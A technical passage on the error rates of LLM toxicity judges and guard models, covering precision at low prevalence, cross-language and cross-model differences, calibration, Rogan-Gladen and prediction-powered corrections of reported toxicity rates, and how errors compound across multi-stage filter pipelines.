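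The judges' errors were also correlated, meaning that they tended to fail on the same replies. Three of the judges had an overall accuracy of between 51% and 59%, but on replies that all the other judges had got wrong, their accuracy fell to between 17% and 30%. If the errors were independent, it would have stayed about the same. The way the researchers selected the replies is a more likely cause than wrong human labels, because harmless replies had to fool one judge to be included. Some of the labels may be wrong, since a label that every judge contradicts is more suspect than most. But when the researchers rechecked 90 labels, they agreed with 95% of them. An error rate of 5% would mean about 140 wrong labels in the balanced set, whereas 971 replies had a label that at most one judge agreed with.

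Disagreement is also hard to interpret without labels. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) had the classifiers from four safety benchmarks each judge every reply that five older models gave to the benchmarks' prompts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Most pairs of classifiers scored below 0.20, and the highest score was 0.38.

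The classifiers measure different things, so their low agreement doesn't show that any of them is inaccurate. Perspective API detects rude comments, for example, and the HarmBench classifier detects compliance with harmful requests. But the low agreement means that a "toxicity rate" from one benchmark isn't comparable with a rate from another, and that a model that passes one benchmark may not pass the rest.

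### How prevalence governs precision

Once an operator knows the TPR and FPR, the precision depends only on the prevalence:

precision = (TPR × prevalence) ÷ (TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

A flag multiplies the odds that a text is toxic by TPR ÷ FPR, which is about 10.6 for the example evaluator. If 1% of texts are toxic, the odds start at 1 to 99, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 9.

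| Prevalence | Precision | False flags per correct flag | FPR needed for 50% precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 91% | 0.1 | 85% |
| 10% | 54% | 0.8 | 9.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.3 | 0.86% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 94 | 0.085% |

Many test sets are half toxic, so an evaluator with a precision of 91% in testing can have a precision of 10% in use, where toxicity is rarer, even if its TPR and FPR stay the same. Raising the TPR hardly helps. If the example evaluator caught every toxic text, its precision at a prevalence of 1% would still be only 11%. To make flags trustworthy when toxicity is rare, an operator has to lower the FPR.

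Current judges have the same problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested eight language models on 766 Reddit posts about AI. They drew the posts at random, without regard to any judge's verdict. Three experienced researchers labelled every post independently, then settled their disagreements, and classed 112 posts (14.6%) as toxic. The published TPR and precision imply the FPRs in this table, and the last column shows the precision at a prevalence of 1% if TPR and FPR stayed the same.

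| Judge | TPR | FPR | Precision | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 17% | 50% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89% | 10% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 5% | 73% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 11% | 54% | 6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 38% | 2% | 73% | 14% |

GLM-4-32B classified 89% of the posts correctly and GPT-5-mini 86%, but GLM-4-32B missed most of the toxic posts, while GPT-5-mini missed almost none. Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-5.4-mini, which had the best F1. GPT-5-mini would be the better choice for someone who wants to remove as much abuse as possible from training data and doesn't mind losing harmless documents. These rates come from posts written by people, so they don't show how accurate the judges would be on text written by language models.

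Even within this study, the error rates must differ between communities. The sample combined communities devoted to the conflict over AI with general forums about AI. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on all the posts, it flagged 30.0% of those in the conflict communities and 4.4% of those in the general forums. An evaluator with an FPR of 5% would flag at least 5% of any collection, so its FPR in the general forums must be lower than the overall figure, and its FPR in the conflict communities is probably higher. Heated posts are harder to judge, so prevalence and error rates often change together. The last column of the table is therefore a rough guide, and replacing it requires labels from the new collection.

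### A school product that cut its false alarms

False flags waste the time of the people who have to read them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, reduced them. The company uses LLM judges to check its tools' output, and each judge looks for one kind of fault, such as harmful content, discriminatory framing, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off. Analysts read the flags and decide whether to change the product. The judges don't block anything, and a separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

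The team changed 21 evaluators by picking a judge model for each and rewriting many of the instructions so that only clear or pervasive faults counted. It also ran most judges several times on each text and flagged the text only if every run did. On 2,482 invented test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, raising precision from 0.6% to 48.9%.

Part of this rise may come from how the team checked the flags. People read all 88 later flags, but the team checked the 4,002 earlier ones with a combination of fixed rules and human review. The team also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the new flag rates are probably somewhat too optimistic. But neither problem could plausibly explain most of an eighty-fold improvement.

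To check whether the evaluators now miss more failures, which is the more important question, the team wrote 570 severe and unmistakable ones, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. All 21 evaluators caught every one of theirs. The evaluator with only 12 cases could still miss up to 26% of such failures, and the one with 79 could miss up to about 5%.

Even a much larger set of severe cases wouldn't show that misses stayed low, because the changes mainly affect moderate ones. Suppose a judge flags a severe text 99% of the time and a moderately toxic one 70% of the time, in independent runs. If all five runs have to flag a text, the judge still catches 95% of the severe texts but only 17% of the moderate ones. Real runs on the same text are not independent, so the loss would be smaller, but a test on severe cases would hardly show it. The team also removed borderline cases from the set, and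 many of the judges had new instructions to pass such cases.

The increase from 24 to 43 correct flags is somewhat reassuring, but 30 of the 43 came from the evaluators for malformed and truncated replies, which have little to do with toxicity. The evaluator for discriminatory framing flagged one case before the changes and none afterwards. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they measured recall (the TPR) only for severe failures. The trade-off may well be right for a team with few analysts and other safeguards in place. To estimate how many failures the evaluators now miss, the team could label a random sample of the 2,410 cases that no evaluator now flags, including moderate failures, without showing the labellers any verdicts.

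### Differences between languages

An evaluator validated in English may do worse in other languages. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) checked GPT-4o-mini on short sentences written to test hate speech detection in the languages of Singapore. Its accuracy was 98.7% in English, 98.5% in Chinese, 93.7% in Malay and 93.3% in Tamil, so its error rate in Tamil was about five times its rate in English. Such test sentences are easier to judge than most real output.

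Models do worse on more natural text. For *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) had people adapt toxic prompts and outputs to 28 languages, and included culture-specific abuse. The ten models they tested had acceptable accuracy but agreed poorly with human raters about overall toxicity, especially on subtle content such as bias and microaggressions (small slights against a group). *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) tested five models on 60 language varieties and found that their judgements varied with dialect, although disagreement with human raters was the most persistent problem.

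Translating an English calibration set is not a good solution, because the right labels may change with the language. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared the RTP-LX labels across regions, each of which had its own three raters. In 54% of 7,400 comparisons, the toxicity label for the adapted text differed from the label for the English original. Some of these differences surely come from chance, since two groups of three English speakers would also disagree at times, and others may come from the adaptation. Still, an operator who copied the English labels would often grade the evaluator against wrong labels. Translation can also affect the evaluator's scores. When *Aya Model* (2024) translated one set of non-toxic English prompts into other languages, some languages consistently scored as more toxic than others.

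Models released in 2026 still score poorly on this dataset. Šuppa and Kopčan tested models that return a probability for each permitted answer, and scored them by how much they improved on always predicting the labels' average frequencies. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. On RTP-LX, the best of ten commercially hosted models scored 0.07, and six scored below zero, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at −0.02. An operator therefore shouldn't take the probabilities at face value. The models' verdicts could still be useful, because the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a model can rank texts in a sensible order but still give poor probabilities.

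Thresholds may not carry over between languages either. Šuppa and Kopčan set thresholds on English text to allow 5% errors in deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task unrelated to toxicity. The same thresholds gave error rates of 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French, two languages with plenty of training text.

### Differences between source models and tasks

The evaluator's errors can also depend on which model wrote the text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on ten chat models' replies to requests designed to get past safety training. The original Llama Guard had an F1 of 44.4% on replies by Llama 2 and 74.6% on replies by Koala, an early open chat model. Guard models trained on replies from a wider range of models tended to score higher.

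F1 exaggerates some of these differences because it falls when harmful replies are rarer, and a cautious model such as Llama 2 probably wrote fewer of them. Llama Guard's confidence was most accurate on Llama 2's replies, even though its F1 was lowest there. An operator comparing two source models should therefore estimate the TPR and FPR for each, since a lower F1 may only mean that one model writes fewer harmful replies.

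The user's request can also affect the verdict on the reply. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on replies that consisted of a single space. The average probability it assigned to "safe" was 63% after a safe request and 16% after an unsafe one. A pipeline that receives many abusive requests may therefore have a higher FPR than one with ordinary users, even if the replies are equally harmless. The calibration set should contain the same mix of requests as the pipeline.

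Changing the task can also have a large effect. When Gugg and colleagues had their five models summarise hateful sentences instead of responding to them, the share of Mistral 7B's outputs that the benchmark's classifier flagged rose from 1.4% to 34.3%. They interpret this as a weakness in the model's safety, but a faithful summary of a hateful sentence has to mention the hateful claim, and a specification that excludes reported abuse would count many such summaries as harmless. Without human labels for the summaries, we can't tell how much of the rise comes from false flags rather than toxic output.

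Sending only the evaluator's uncertain verdicts to people is a poor way to find errors if the evaluator is confident when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues grouped each guard model's verdicts by confidence and measured the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct verdicts. For example, a group with 99% confidence and 80% correct verdicts has a gap of 19 points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Even the best guard models had average calibration errors of 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on replies, and several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On requests designed to get past safety training, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

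Rescaling the confidence scores helped only modestly when Liu and colleagues fitted the adjustment on one dataset and applied it to others. An operator can still review the uncertain verdicts first, but should also check a random sample of the confident ones, including "safe" verdicts.

Error rates also go out of date. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not changed. An operator can catch such a change by keeping the labelled texts and rerunning the evaluator on them after every update to its model or prompt. The old texts won't reflect changes in the pipeline's own output, so the operator also needs to label new ones when the source model, language or task changes.

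## Correcting a reported toxicity rate for evaluator error

When an evaluator flags 12% of a system's replies as toxic, the true rate may be very different, because the evaluator flags some non-toxic replies and misses some toxic ones. An operator who has measured the evaluator's TPR and FPR on a calibration set can use them to estimate the true rate from the observed one.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

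The evaluator correctly flags some toxic texts and wrongly flags some others, so

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

With the usual TPR of 85%, FPR of 8% and prevalence of 10%, the observed rate is 8% + 77% × 10% = 15.7%, which matches the 1,570 flags in the usual 10,000 texts. Solving for the true rate gives

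true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. An observed rate of 12% gives an estimated true rate of 4% ÷ 77%, or 5.2%.

The correction can reverse a ranking. In this invented comparison, the same evaluator judges two systems but has a lower FPR on the second.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
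|---|---:|---:|
| Observed rate | 12% | 10% |
| TPR | 85% | 85% |
| FPR | 8% | 3% |
| Corrected rate | 5.2% | 8.5% |

Such a difference in FPR is plausible because some judges flag harmless comments far more often when they contain the word "you". A system that constantly addresses the user could therefore receive many more false flags than one that writes like an encyclopedia.

The corrected rate is much less certain than the observed one. With 10,000 judged texts, the 95% interval for System 1's observed rate is 11.4% to 12.6%. But if the operator estimated the error rates from 100 toxic and 400 non-toxic texts, the interval for the true rate is 1.8% to 8.6%. If each system had its own calibration set of that size, the 3.3-point gap between the corrected rates would have a margin of error of 4.0 points, so the evidence would favour the reversed ranking but not establish it.

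The formula also divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies any error in the other numbers. The factor is 1.3 for the example evaluator, but 5 for one with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. The estimate can even be negative. An observed rate of 7% with an FPR of 8% gives −1.3%, which may be due to chance or to an FPR that is wrong for these texts. An operator who rounds the estimate up to zero could miss that the FPR is wrong.

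### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Sometimes an operator only needs to show that the true rate is below some limit, such as 5%. *Noisy but Valid* provides a test for this. The test's starting assumption is that the rate is at or above the limit, and it is rejected only if the data provide enough evidence against it. The operator chooses the significance level, here also 5%, which is the accepted risk of passing a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit.

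The first step is to convert the limit to an observed rate. If a system's true rate were exactly 5%, the evaluator would flag about 8% + 77% × 5% = 11.85% of its texts. Chance could easily produce a result slightly below that, so the system passes only if its observed rate is below a lower, critical threshold:

critical threshold = converted limit − 1.645 × √(A + B + C)

The factor 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, since a normally distributed quantity has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The table gives the values of A, B and C, the three sources of variance, for 10,000 judged texts and a calibration set of 100 toxic and 400 non-toxic texts.

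| Term | Source of uncertainty | Formula | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Which texts the evaluator judged | converted limit × (1 − converted limit) ÷ judged texts | 0.000010 | 6% |
| B | The estimate of the TPR | limit² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ toxic calibration texts | 0.000003 | 2% |
| C | The estimate of the FPR | (1 − limit)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ non-toxic calibration texts | 0.000166 | 92% |

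The square root of the sum is 0.0134, so the critical threshold is 11.85% minus 2.2 points, or about 9.6%. An observed rate of 9.6% corresponds to a true rate of about 2.1%. To show that its true rate is below 5%, a system therefore needs a corrected rate below 2.1%. (Terms B and C assume that the toxic and non-toxic calibration texts are each a simple random sample. An operator who sampled by verdict and weighted the results needs different terms.)

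Error in the estimated FPR matters most because nearly all the texts are non-toxic. Judging a million texts instead of 10,000 would raise the highest corrected rate that passes only from 2.1% to 2.2%, while labelling 1,600 non-toxic calibration texts instead of 400 would raise it to 3.4%. A higher flagging threshold can help even more. If the evaluator caught only 70% of toxic texts but wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, systems with corrected rates of up to 3.7% would pass with the original calibration set.

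In the original case, an operator who can get only 500 human labels would do better without the evaluator. If people labelled 500 random replies, a system would pass with up to 16 toxic ones (3.2%). A system with a true toxicity rate of 2% would pass this direct test about 97% of the time, but the evaluator-based test only about half the time.

*Noisy but Valid* gives a condition for when the evaluator helps. The calibration error, √(B + C) ÷ (TPR − FPR), remains even with unlimited judged texts, so the evaluator helps only if this error is smaller than the sampling error from the same number of hand labels, √(true rate × (1 − true rate) ÷ labels). At a true rate of 2%, the calibration error is 1.7 percentage points and the sampling error is 0.6, so the evaluator does not help.

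The evaluator-based test makes more sense for an operator who reuses one calibration set for many checks. But any chance error in that set affects every check. If the set overstates the FPR, the operator will be too lenient each time.

The researchers tried the test on comments from a Jigsaw dataset and on offensive tweets. In these experiments, the "failure rate" is how often a small language model misclassified the texts, not the share of texts that were toxic. Another model, usually a larger one, judged each classification. In a third experiment, the failure rate is the share of unsafe replies from Alpaca 7B, an early chat model. Over 1,000 trials per setting, the test kept wrongful passes to about 5%. It correctly passed more systems than a test using only hand labels when the judge was accurate, but not when the judge was poor.

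The researchers also required two judging prompts to agree before counting a failure on the Jigsaw comments. They report that this lowered the FPR, which is the most useful improvement when failures are rare, and raised the TPR. The higher TPR is odd, because requiring both prompts to agree can't catch more failures than either prompt catches alone.

Very small calibration sets can be badly misleading. Four published sets of 25 tweets, all for the same classifier and judge, were chosen to show how the test can succeed or fail. They gave estimated FPRs of 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. With the 53% estimate, the test passed the classifier even though its true error rate was 41%, above the limit of 30%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would have put that error rate at −17%, which is impossible, so anyone who also calculated the corrected rate would have noticed the problem.

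### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the observed rate without estimating the TPR or FPR. People label a random sample of the collection, and the operator measures how far the evaluator's rate in that sample exceeds theirs:

estimate = observed rate − (evaluator's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 500 random replies from System 1 and call 26 of them (5.2%) toxic, while the evaluator flags 60 (12%). The evaluator's rate is 6.8 percentage points higher than the human rate, and subtracting that difference from the observed rate of 12% gives a corrected rate of 5.2%.

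Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large random samples, this method is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect. They also recommend a tuned version, called PPI++:

estimate = human rate in the sample + weight × (observed rate − evaluator's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the evaluator. The best weight depends on how closely the evaluator's verdicts follow the human labels. The table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to System 1, with 10,000 judged texts and 500 random labels.

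| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen estimate | ±3.3 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±2.5 points |
| The 500 hand labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight, 0.34 | ±1.7 points |

Both of the simpler corrections are less precise than using the hand labels alone. PPI++ does improve precision by using the evaluator's verdicts, but the gain is modest, since about 680 hand labels would give the same precision without the evaluator. At a true rate near 5%, the evaluator's false flags outnumber its correct ones, so its verdicts give fairly little information about which texts are toxic.

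Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real data, though the labels recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred, not toxicity. They used 10% of each dataset for calibration, which gave them 41 to 49 labels. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were nearly useless, with widths of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. However, the usual formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 from the hand labels alone, so using the judges probably didn't help. These judges were much weaker than the example evaluator, with a TPR only 14 to 46 points above the FPR.

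Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the collection, or known sampling probabilities that the operator can use as weights. Without weights, the calibration set of 100 toxic and 400 non-toxic texts would give a wrong answer. The evaluator flags 117 of those 500 texts, or 23.4%, when 20% are toxic. The correction would therefore subtract only 3.4 points, and the estimate would be 8.6% instead of 5.2%.

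The Rogan-Gladen estimate doesn't require the calibration set to have the same share of toxic texts as the collection, so an operator can use labels from earlier work. If those labels gave the exact TPR and FPR, the margin of error for System 1 would be ±0.8 points, smaller than for any method in the table. But reusing labels only works if the old error rates apply to the new texts.

### Using bounds on the error rates

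An operator who doesn't know the exact TPR and FPR may still be able to estimate a range for each. Suppose the observed rate is 12%, the TPR is between 75% and 95%, and the FPR is between 5% and 10%. The true rate is then between 2.4%, when the TPR and FPR are both at their upper limits, and 10%, when both are at their lower limits. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the FPR. If the FPR were known to be 8%, the range would shrink to between 4.6% and 6.0%.

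*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* searches for the true rate, TPR and FPR that together make a small set of human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable, while keeping the TPR and FPR within bounds. The bounds are 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled texts, which means that, given only the labels, each has a 75% chance of containing the true value. For the calibration set of 100 toxic and 400 non-toxic texts, they would allow a TPR of roughly 80% to 88% and an FPR of roughly 7% to 10%. The bounds are wider when there are fewer labels.

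This improved the estimates slightly. On the Jigsaw comments and Alpaca's replies, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best methods that set no limits, so the typical error was up to about 5% smaller. When the researchers grouped texts by the judge's confidence and applied the method to each group, the mean squared error fell by up to 23% on the comments and 30% on the replies, mostly when labels were scarce.

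Limits that exclude the true error rates bias the estimate, and more data doesn't remove that bias. The researchers analysed the extreme case, in which someone fixes the TPR and FPR at slightly wrong values. With few labels, the estimate can still be more accurate than one without restrictions, because fixing the values removes so much random error. That advantage disappears as the data grow and the random error shrinks. At a true rate of 5%, a one-point error in the FPR causes 19 times as much bias as a one-point error in the TPR, so a general impression that a judge is good is a poor basis for a limit on its FPR. Limits that exclude the true values can also make the test in *Noisy but Valid* pass too many systems.

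### When a correction doesn't carry over to another system

Operators often measure an evaluator's error rates once and use them for every system they compare. Suppose the operator applied the error rates measured on System 1 to System 2. Using an FPR of 8% instead of the correct 3% would give System 2 a corrected rate of 2.6%, which is much further from the true rate of 8.5% than the observed 10% was. The correction would also leave the two systems in the wrong order and widen the gap between them.

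Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, worked out the size of this error. They studied judges that decide whether AI agents completed a task, but the same formula applies to toxicity:

bias = [true rate × (TPR difference) + (1 − true rate) × (FPR difference)] ÷ (calibration TPR − calibration FPR)

Each difference is the evaluator's TPR or FPR on the new system minus the same rate on the calibration set. For System 2, the TPR difference is zero and the FPR difference is −5 points, so the bias is −5.9 points. Two systems swap ranks when their biases differ by more than the true gap between them and in the opposite direction.

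A judge's error rates can differ between systems even if it isn't told which system wrote a text and judges identical texts the same way, because the systems write different kinds of text. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that assessed web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Longer records may also differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

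In their own simulation of four agents, they corrected every agent's score using the judge's exact average error rates. The largest bias was 24.5 points, and the correction never produced the right ranking in 250 runs. More calibration labels wouldn't have helped, since the averages were already exact. The simulation shows how badly a shared correction can fail, but not how often this happens with real judges. Having the judge vote several times on each text doesn't reliably fix the problem either. A majority vote makes the judge's usual verdict on each text more consistent, whether that verdict is right or wrong, so the bias can grow or shrink.

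Estimating separate error rates for each kind of text can solve the problem, but it takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided their records into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the records to be evaluated were in groups with at least five labels of each class, compared with 80% with 4,800 labels.

Where labels are missing, one recommendation is to report a range. Suppose 20% of a system's replies are in a language with no calibration labels, and toxic replies in the other languages make up 4% of all replies. Without further assumptions, the system's toxicity rate could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the replies in the unlabelled language are toxic, to 24%, if all of them are.

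They prefer to correct the rate by labelling a random sample of each system's own output. The operator first predicts how likely each text is to be toxic, using the evaluator's verdict and other features. For each labelled text, the operator then adds a correction to the prediction: the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability of choosing that text for labelling. The average over all texts, labelled or not, is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as each prediction doesn't use that text's own label. In the four-agent simulation, this kept the largest bias below 0.3 points.

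A small sample of flagged texts is often enough to show that the assumed FPR is wrong. With System 1's error rates, the operator would expect only 22% of System 2's flags to be correct, but 73% are. If people labelled 50 of the flagged replies, they would find about 36 toxic ones instead of the expected 11. This check takes much less work than building a new calibration set, but it detects changes in the TPR poorly.

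### How much depends on the choice of judge

A confidence interval normally covers only the uncertainty from sampling texts, but a different judge or prompt could also have changed the result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error". Messing had three judges use five wordings of the judging prompt to rate 141 replies by four chat models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing then used a statistical model to divide the variance of the average safety score among its sources.

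| Source of variance | Share | Does it shrink with more items? |
|---|---:|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% | No |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% | Yes |
| Disagreement between judges about particular items | 16.7% | Yes |
| Judges' different reactions to the prompt's wording | 12.4% | No |
| All other sources | 6.3% | Partly |

The largest share of the variance comes from some judges being stricter than others overall. Adding items doesn't reduce this share, because a strict judge is just as strict on the new items. No matter how many items are added, the variance would fall by at most 44% and the standard error by at most a quarter. By Messing's estimate, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The exact shares are uncertain because the study had only three judges. The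 three judge-related sources together account for 73% of the variance, but this ranged from 68% to 83% when Messing left out one judge at a time.

A larger sample can make an ordinary confidence interval less trustworthy. In simulations using chatbot preference data, Messing calculated 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts, because they had narrowed around one judge's result.

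That average may still be wrong, since total evaluation error covers variation between judges but not any bias they share. Suppose two evaluators judge System 1, whose true rate is 5.2%. Both have a TPR of 85%, but one has an FPR of 8% and the other 3%. They therefore flag 12.0% and 7.3% of the replies, an average of 9.6%. Adding more evaluators like them would make the average more stable but would not bring it closer to 5.2%. Correcting each evaluator's result for its own error rates gives 5.2% in both cases.

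An operator should therefore correct each judge's result before averaging. The correction may also remove much of the variance between judges, but we can't tell how much from Messing's analysis, which used no human labels. Neither correction nor averaging can remove a bias in the human labels. If the labellers treat all swearing as toxic when the specification doesn't, the corrected rate will include harmless swearing.

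### What to publish with a toxicity rate

Readers can check a correction only if they have the counts behind it. The table shows what a developer could publish for System 1.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Model version, full prompt, flagging threshold, number of runs per text, treatment of refusals |
| Observed rate | 1,200 flags on 10,000 replies (12.0%) |
| Calibration set | 100 toxic replies with 85 flags and 400 non-toxic replies with 32 flags, all from System 1, with the sampling method and labelling date |
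| Corrected rate | 5.2% by the Rogan-Gladen formula, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 8.6% |
| Other judges and prompts | The result for each, corrected with its own error rates |
| Gaps | The share of replies in languages or of types with no calibration labels |
| Choices along the way | Every judge, prompt and threshold tried, and the rule for when to stop labelling |

The last item matters because a developer who tries many judges and publishes only the most flattering result will report a rate that is too low, even if each attempt was reasonable. Stopping the labelling when the result looks good has a similar effect. Ameur and colleagues simulated an operator who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every new case, up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 54% of the runs. They offer a wider interval that stays valid however often the operator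 recalculates it. A simpler solution is to fix the number of labels in advance.

Readers also need to know which sources of variation an interval covers. Messing found that several benchmarks publish intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same items, so they are too narrow for claims about new texts or other judges.

A developer with no human labels can still publish the observed rate, but should call it a flag rate. This rate can reveal a sudden change in a system if the evaluator and the kind of text stay the same. It doesn't show how much of the system's output is toxic, or that a system with a flag rate of 10% is safer than one with 12%.

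## Tracing errors through a pipeline of several stages

In a pipeline, a toxicity verdict decides what the next stage receives, so a wrong verdict can affect later stages. When a filter misses a toxic text, a later model may be trained on it, summarise it or reply to it. When the filter wrongly flags a harmless text, later stages never receive it and can't restore it. A pipeline that keeps generating until a judge approves something will favour texts that the judge wrongly approves. A later judge may also repeat an earlier judge's mistake, in which case the second check adds little safety.

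### Adding a second filter

From the usual 10,000 texts, the example evaluator removes 850 toxic texts and 720 harmless ones. The table shows what happens when a second filter checks the texts that pass.

| Filters | Toxic texts left | Harmless texts left | Toxic share of output | Harmless texts lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One evaluator | 150 | 8,280 | 1.8% | 720 |
| The same deterministic evaluator twice | 150 | 8,280 | 1.8% | 720 |
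| A second evaluator with independent errors | 23 | 7,618 | 0.3% | 1,382 |

Running a deterministic evaluator a second time removes nothing more, because it gives each text the same verdict as before. A second evaluator with the same error rates but independent errors catches 85% of the remaining toxic texts. But only 1.8% of the texts it receives are toxic, so five out of six texts it removes are harmless (662 harmless and 128 toxic).

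The lost texts may not be a random selection. If the evaluator flags all harmless swearing, a model trained on the output will have no examples of it, however many other harmless texts remain.

A miss rate of 15% may also be optimistic. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. With those miss rates and the example FPR of 8%, the output of one filter would be 4.0% or 5.7% toxic.

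### Retrying until a reply passes

Some pipelines generate a new reply whenever the evaluator flags one. This helps if the model can write a harmless reply to the prompt, but can backfire if the model can't.

Suppose a model writes only toxic replies to 1,000 of 10,000 prompts and only harmless replies to the rest. With one attempt per prompt, the pipeline delivers 150 toxic replies and 8,280 harmless ones, the same numbers as the filter alone. With up to four attempts, each of the 1,000 prompts has a 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, chance of getting a toxic reply past the filter. The pipeline then delivers 478 toxic replies and nearly all 9,000 harmless ones, and the toxic share of delivered replies rises from 1.8% to 5.0%.

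This calculation assumes that the evaluator's errors on successive replies are independent. If the evaluator tended to give all replies to one prompt the same verdict, retrying would let through fewer extra toxic replies. Choosing the reply with the lowest toxicity score has a similar weakness, because among equally toxic replies it picks the one whose toxicity the evaluator underestimates most. An operator could limit the number of retries, or use a stricter threshold after the first flag, since the next reply is more likely to be toxic after a flag.

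### What the compounding formula counts

If three stages are each 85% accurate, the chance of at least one error is commonly calculated as 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to three GPT-4 judges that check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. The 39% was calculated rather than measured, and none of the 49 healthcare studies in the review had quantified how judges' errors spread.

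The formula gives the probability of a wrong result only if any single error makes the result wrong. If three filters have the example error rates, err independently, and remove whatever they flag, a toxic text has a 39% chance of being missed by at least one of them. But it gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.3% of the time. The formula does apply to harmless texts, because a single flag is enough to remove one, so the three filters together remove 1 − 0.92³, or 22%, of them.

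Some errors have no effect on the result. For example, a false flag on a candidate reply doesn't matter if the pipeline would have chosen another candidate anyway.

Li and colleagues write that correlation between errors increases the compound error, but their own equation gives a decrease, to about 19% at a correlation of 0.6. A decrease is the right direction, because errors that fall on the same texts affect fewer texts in total. The equation is only a rough approximation, since it gives 6% for perfectly correlated errors when the answer must be 15%. Correlation is harmful in the chain of filters, where it raises the chance that all three miss a toxic text from 0.3% towards 15%.

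The figure of 0.6 is an agreement rate, not a correlation. It comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This measure would be useless for yes-or-no toxicity verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong about a text always give the same verdict.

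### How much judges' errors overlap

Most measurements of overlap come from tasks other than toxicity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

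effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although picking the best judge after seeing the results slightly overstates its accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

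The same correlation would make a second toxicity filter much less useful. If each filter misses a share m of the toxic texts and their errors have a correlation of r, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 15% and r at 0.39, 7.2% of the toxic texts get past both filters. In the usual collection, 72 toxic texts would remain instead of 23, making up 0.9% of the output instead of 0.3%. The filters would also remove 1,124 harmless texts instead of 1,382.

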